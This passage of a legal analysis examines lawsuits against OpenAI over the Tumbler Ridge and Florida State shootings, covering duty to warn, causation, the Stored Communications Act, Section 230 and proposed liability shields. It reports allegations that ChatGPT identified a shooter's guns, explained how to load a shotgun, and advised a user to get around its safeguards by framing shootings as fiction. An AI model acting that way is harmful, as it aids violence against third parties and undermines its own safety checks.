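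Those figures don't show how many dangerous requests ChatGPT granted. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. The refusals may even help the plaintiffs a little, since they suggest OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected a problem.

Corley had not ruled on either motion by December 8, but on December 3 she ordered the release of most of the chat passages that the plaintiffs quoted, with narrow exceptions such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had wanted the court to seal those passages. It had also refused to give the province the shooter's chats, as the province's attorney general complained in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

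The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. The decision leaves open whether the Act applies, since OpenAI could make a better argument in another case, but providers can no longer take the Act's protections for granted.

### Florida State University and other American cases

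Police say a student, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026 for gross negligence and selling a defective product. According to Joshi's *Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and told him how to load a shotgun shortly before the attack. She alleges that his chats "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he was planning violence, but that ChatGPT never passed them to a person for review.

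OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. It asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also relied on the First Amendment, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes Joshi's reply. The motion appears to be pending. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage, that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if it is, a free-speech defence would cover what ChatGPT told Ikner better than a failure to have someone read the chats.

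Others have sued over the same shooting, including Reese Gourley, a survivor who filed in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on June 1. The state alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers, and that OpenAI aided and abetted mass shooters, including the one at Florida State, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The case moved to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state can punish a company for misleading customers without proving that the company owed a duty to the people who were shot, so the marketing claim avoids the hardest problem in the families' suits.

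A suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself has also survived an early challenge. In April a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's argument that the family was improperly pursuing two cases at once, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

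### Whether a provider owes strangers a duty

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's supreme court held that a plaintiff seeking an exception must first show that the defendant had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim, or that some other circumstance created a duty to protect. Courts then consider whether policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants, should limit that duty.

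The families could compare OpenAI's relationship with the shooter to a therapist's with a patient, as in *Tarasoff*. She evidently confided in ChatGPT at length. But OpenAI had not examined her or agreed to treat her, and it has hundreds of millions of other users. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) also favours OpenAI. A man died after using a website to find a drug dealer, and the Ninth Circuit held that the site owed him no duty because its features treated all content alike.

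ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the families have another argument that the plaintiff in *Dyroff* lacked. A company whose product makes an attack more dangerous may owe ordinary care to the people it endangers, even without a special relationship. This is probably why the plaintiffs challenge ChatGPT's design as well as OpenAI's silence. If they win only on design, providers will have reason to build safer chatbots but will learn little about when they must call the police.

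The families could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it created a team to find dangerous users. American courts sometimes hold volunteers to a standard of care, but usually only if their efforts made things worse or someone relied on them. The Canadian police can hardly have relied on a warning system they were not part of. The ban might have made things worse if it hid the shooter from OpenAI, but she opened another account.

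If the cases move to British Columbia, the families may have a slightly better precedent. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that hosts of private parties generally owe no duty to people injured by a guest who drives drunk. The court distinguished these hosts from bars, which profit from selling alcohol and can monitor how much customers drink. Like a bar, OpenAI runs a business and monitors its users, but a bartender who sees a drunk customer pick up car keys has much clearer evidence of danger.

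The aiding and abetting claim requires more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the terrorist group's accounts. The families will probably need to show that OpenAI knowingly gave the shooter substantial help, and an automated reply that no employee saw is weak evidence of that.

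### Knowledge and causation

OpenAI has a much weaker defense over what it knew in the Tumbler Ridge cases than in the Florida State case. Its staff debated whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so it cannot easily argue that the danger was unforeseeable. It can argue only that what they read fell short of a serious threat. In the Florida case, Joshi alleges that nobody reviewed the chats, so she has to argue that OpenAI should have known of the danger.

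If courts impose liability only for actual knowledge, they will discourage monitoring, as a duty to report might. Liability for what a provider should have known would fix that, but judges would then have to decide how closely a company must watch private conversations.

A provider can also know that a user is dangerous without knowing who is at risk. The shooter's messages in June 2025 may not have named a school or a person, and California's rule for therapists applies only if there is a reasonably identifiable victim.

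The plaintiffs must then prove causation, normally by showing that the attack would probably not have happened if OpenAI had acted properly. A one-in-three chance that police would have prevented the shooting would be a strong reason to call them, but it would not meet this standard. Much depends on what the police would have done after a call. They already knew that the shooter was unstable, so OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have changed little. The families can answer that the police had not seen her describe gun violence.

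OpenAI also says that after ChatGPT gave a series of safe responses in late 2025, the shooter complained about the newer version, said she would switch to another AI model, and then cut her use by more than 90%. If that is right, it weakens the claim that ChatGPT kept guiding her until the shooting, but it does not affect the argument about June, when a referral might have brought officers to her home before she moved away from ChatGPT.

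According to Joshi's complaint in the Florida case, Ikner reached the campus garage at about 11 a.m. and began shooting at about 11:57. If the questions he asked in the garage were the first to alarm the provider, it would have had less than an hour to review them, find the right police force and get officers there. Joshi's case on this point is therefore much stronger if the earlier chats were alarming.

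### Claims by users who were wrongly reported

A user whom a provider reports by mistake would have a much harder time in court than these families. Even a user who learns of the referral has to find a legal claim that fits.

The Stored Communications Act lets people sue a provider that knowingly discloses their messages without a valid exception. Damages start at $1,000, although some courts require proof of actual loss. A provider sued over a referral to the police would argue that there was an emergency or that the user had consented. OpenAI made the consent argument in August 2026, in a privacy suit that was not about the police. It said the plaintiff had accepted terms that "expressly inform users" of possible disclosure, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If courts accept this argument, a privacy policy could also defeat most claims over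 referrals.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact. A provider may make one by telling police "this man is planning a massacre," but not by forwarding the user's exact words. Providers therefore protect themselves as well as the user when they send the messages with the surrounding replies and say plainly what they don't know.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also gives people who report crimes some protection. In *Hagberg v. California Federal Bank* (2004), the state's supreme court held that a bank could not be liable for defamation after staff wrongly suspected a customer of passing a bad cheque and called the police. The legislature later removed this protection for callers who know their report is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true, but an honest, careless referral is probably still protected.

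A contract claim looks weakest. OpenAI's privacy policy gives the company wide discretion to disclose data, so a user would have to argue that the company's narrower public statements about imminent harm were binding promises. Consumer terms also usually cap damages at a small sum.

### What section 2707(e) and Section 230 protect

Section 2707(e) of the Stored Communications Act gives a provider a complete defence to claims under the Act or any other law if it relied in good faith on a warrant, a court order or a "statutory authorization". The emergency exception is arguably a statutory authorisation, though the section does not name it. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services* (2017), the Fifth Circuit protected a phone company that had given a customer's records to police, who described the situation as an emergency.

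A misuse team that honestly and reasonably believed a school was in danger should thus have a good defence, even if the user turned out to be writing a novel. The defence is less certain if the provider decided on its own, without a request from an officer, that there was an emergency. The defence also depends on the Act, so if a court holds that the Act does not cover chatbots, providers will be free of its ban on disclosure but may lose this defence against other claims.

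Section 2707(e) protects only disclosure, so it is no help to OpenAI in a suit over its silence.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects a social network from most suits over what its users post. A chatbot's replies are different, as Joshi argues in her complaint, because the company that built the model is at least partly responsible for creating them. OpenAI has nevertheless cited Section 230 in its defence to a suit over a teenager's suicide, according to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*. It could argue that a reply merely reworks what the user and others have written, but this seems unconvincing when the reply is new advice about a particular gun.

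Section 230 also offers little protection against a failure-to-warn claim. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modelling website knew two men were using it to find rape victims and did not warn her. The Ninth Circuit let her claim proceed because it did not depend on treating the owner as a publisher. The court did not decide whether the owner owed her a duty to warn, which the Tumbler Ridge families also have to establish in their case.

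Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. This should help a provider defend a ban, but probably not a call to the police, because the call doesn't remove any material.

### Four possible shields

A legislature could shield a provider from liability for any report it makes, only for reports made in good faith, for following an approved procedure, or for reasonably deciding not to report. These shields would have very different effects in the hypothetical school case, in which a user names a building and describes a weapon but gives no date.

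Suppose the misuse team thinks that one such user in 200 will attack. A missed attack would cost the company $20 million on average, allowing for the chance that it wins in court. A wrong referral would cost only $5,000, because few users find out and fewer sue. Staying silent about the user therefore has an expected cost of $100,000 ($20 million divided by 200), while a referral has an expected cost of just under $5,000, so the company will refer the user even without a shield.

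In general, a company that cares only about these costs will refer a user when the odds of an attack exceed the cost of a wrong referral divided by the cost of a missed attack. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Shield | Cost of a wrong referral | Cost of a missed attack | The company refers when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $20 million | Odds exceed 1 to 4,000 |
| Any report | $0 | $20 million | There is any risk at all |
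| Good-faith reports | $500 | $20 million | Odds exceed 1 to 40,000 |
| Approved procedure | $0 if followed | $0 if followed | The procedure says so |
| Reasonable silence | $5,000 | $500,000 | Odds exceed 1 to 100 |

The two shields for reports reduce a legal risk that was already tiny. They would make defensive reporting worse, unless the company faced no liability for failing to report. That is roughly the current position under American law, where a shield might encourage a nervous provider to make a report it would otherwise avoid.

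**A shield for any report** would resemble the protection that most courts give banks for suspicious activity reports. The provider would refer the school case at once, possibly without anyone reading it. It could safely look for more cases, because sending each one to the police would remove the risk. It would have little reason to record its doubts, and the police would get many reports with no indication of which ones mattered.

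**A good-faith shield** is closer to section 2258B, which withholds protection from providers that report child abuse material maliciously or recklessly. The provider would still refer the school case, but it would want a person to read the chat first and note why it was alarming. The $500 in the table is the cost of occasionally proving good faith. Records would help an honest company, but they could also show that a reviewer had called the threat a joke. Lawyers might therefore advise staff to write less.

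**A procedure shield** would protect the provider whether or not it referred the user, as long as it followed rules that a regulator had approved. In the school case, these might require review by a trained person within an hour, a second opinion if the user named a target, and a referral if the user seemed to have a weapon. The provider would keep thorough records, because it could lose the shield over a missing entry. The rules could also require the provider to scan for misuse, although in the United States such a requirement could endanger prosecutions.

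The proposal in *Between 988 and 911* comes closest to this design. The weakness is that staff may follow the steps without thinking. If the rules required a date before a referral, the provider could ignore the school case and still be fully protected.

**A shield for reasonable silence** would reduce the larger cost, that of a missed attack. Suppose the average fell to $500,000, mostly in legal fees. Silence in the school case would then have an expected cost of $2,500, about half the cost of a referral, so the company would stay silent. Many parents would think that one chance in 200 of an attack justified a visit from the police. A court might agree and find the silence unreasonable, but it would be deciding after an attack, when the warning would look more obvious than it had before.

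Whether the shield encouraged companies to look would depend on how it was drafted. If it covered a company that had never read the chat, companies would do best not to look. It should therefore protect only a decision that a person made for reasons written down at the time. The Tumbler Ridge allegations show why these records matter, since OpenAI would have a decent claim to the shield if trained reviewers decided that the threat was not serious enough, but hardly any claim if executives overruled the reviewers to protect the company's image.

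### Objections to shields

Any shield that protects referrals risks encouraging careless reporting. A company could send police to a novelist's home because a reviewer had read only one line of a conversation, and owe the novelist nothing. Defenders of a shield can reply that the law could still penalize reckless reports, and that a regulator could audit a sample of referrals to check whether anyone had read the surrounding conversation. Audits are probably the better protection, because a novelist who never learns of the referral can't seek a penalty for it.

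A wrongly reported user also needs a remedy. Delayed notice would help, and an appeal could restore a closed account and require the provider to tell the police that it had been wrong. Neither would compensate someone who had spent weeks in jail. The law could require the provider to pay a fixed sum for a serious mistake, without the user having to prove fault.

Such payments would also improve the company's incentives. If a wrong referral cost the company $50,000 instead of $5,000, it would refer users only when the odds of an attack exceeded 1 to 400. It would still refer the school case but drop many weaker ones. But payments set too high would discourage referrals that might save lives.

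Families have their own reasons to oppose any liability shield that protects companies when they give no warning. They would lose compensation and a way to find out what happened, since a lawsuit can force a company to produce its records. British Columbia could not get the shooter's chats by asking for them. A regulator with the power to demand records after every attack and publish its findings could provide much of the same information, but it would not compensate families for costs such as an injured child's care.

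The tipline proposed in *Closing the Reporting Gap* would also relieve providers of potential liability, without excusing a bad decision, because the tipline would decide whether to call the police. But the public would then have to decide whether anyone could sue the tipline. If a legislature gave it immunity, families would have no one to sue over a decision not to call the police.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* asks for a safe harbour only for work against child abuse material. In court, however, OpenAI is asking for broader protection than any of the four shields would give. If Corley rules that providers have no duty to warn, they would be protected from negligence suits for failing to warn, even when that failure was unreasonable, without having to follow a procedure or keep records.
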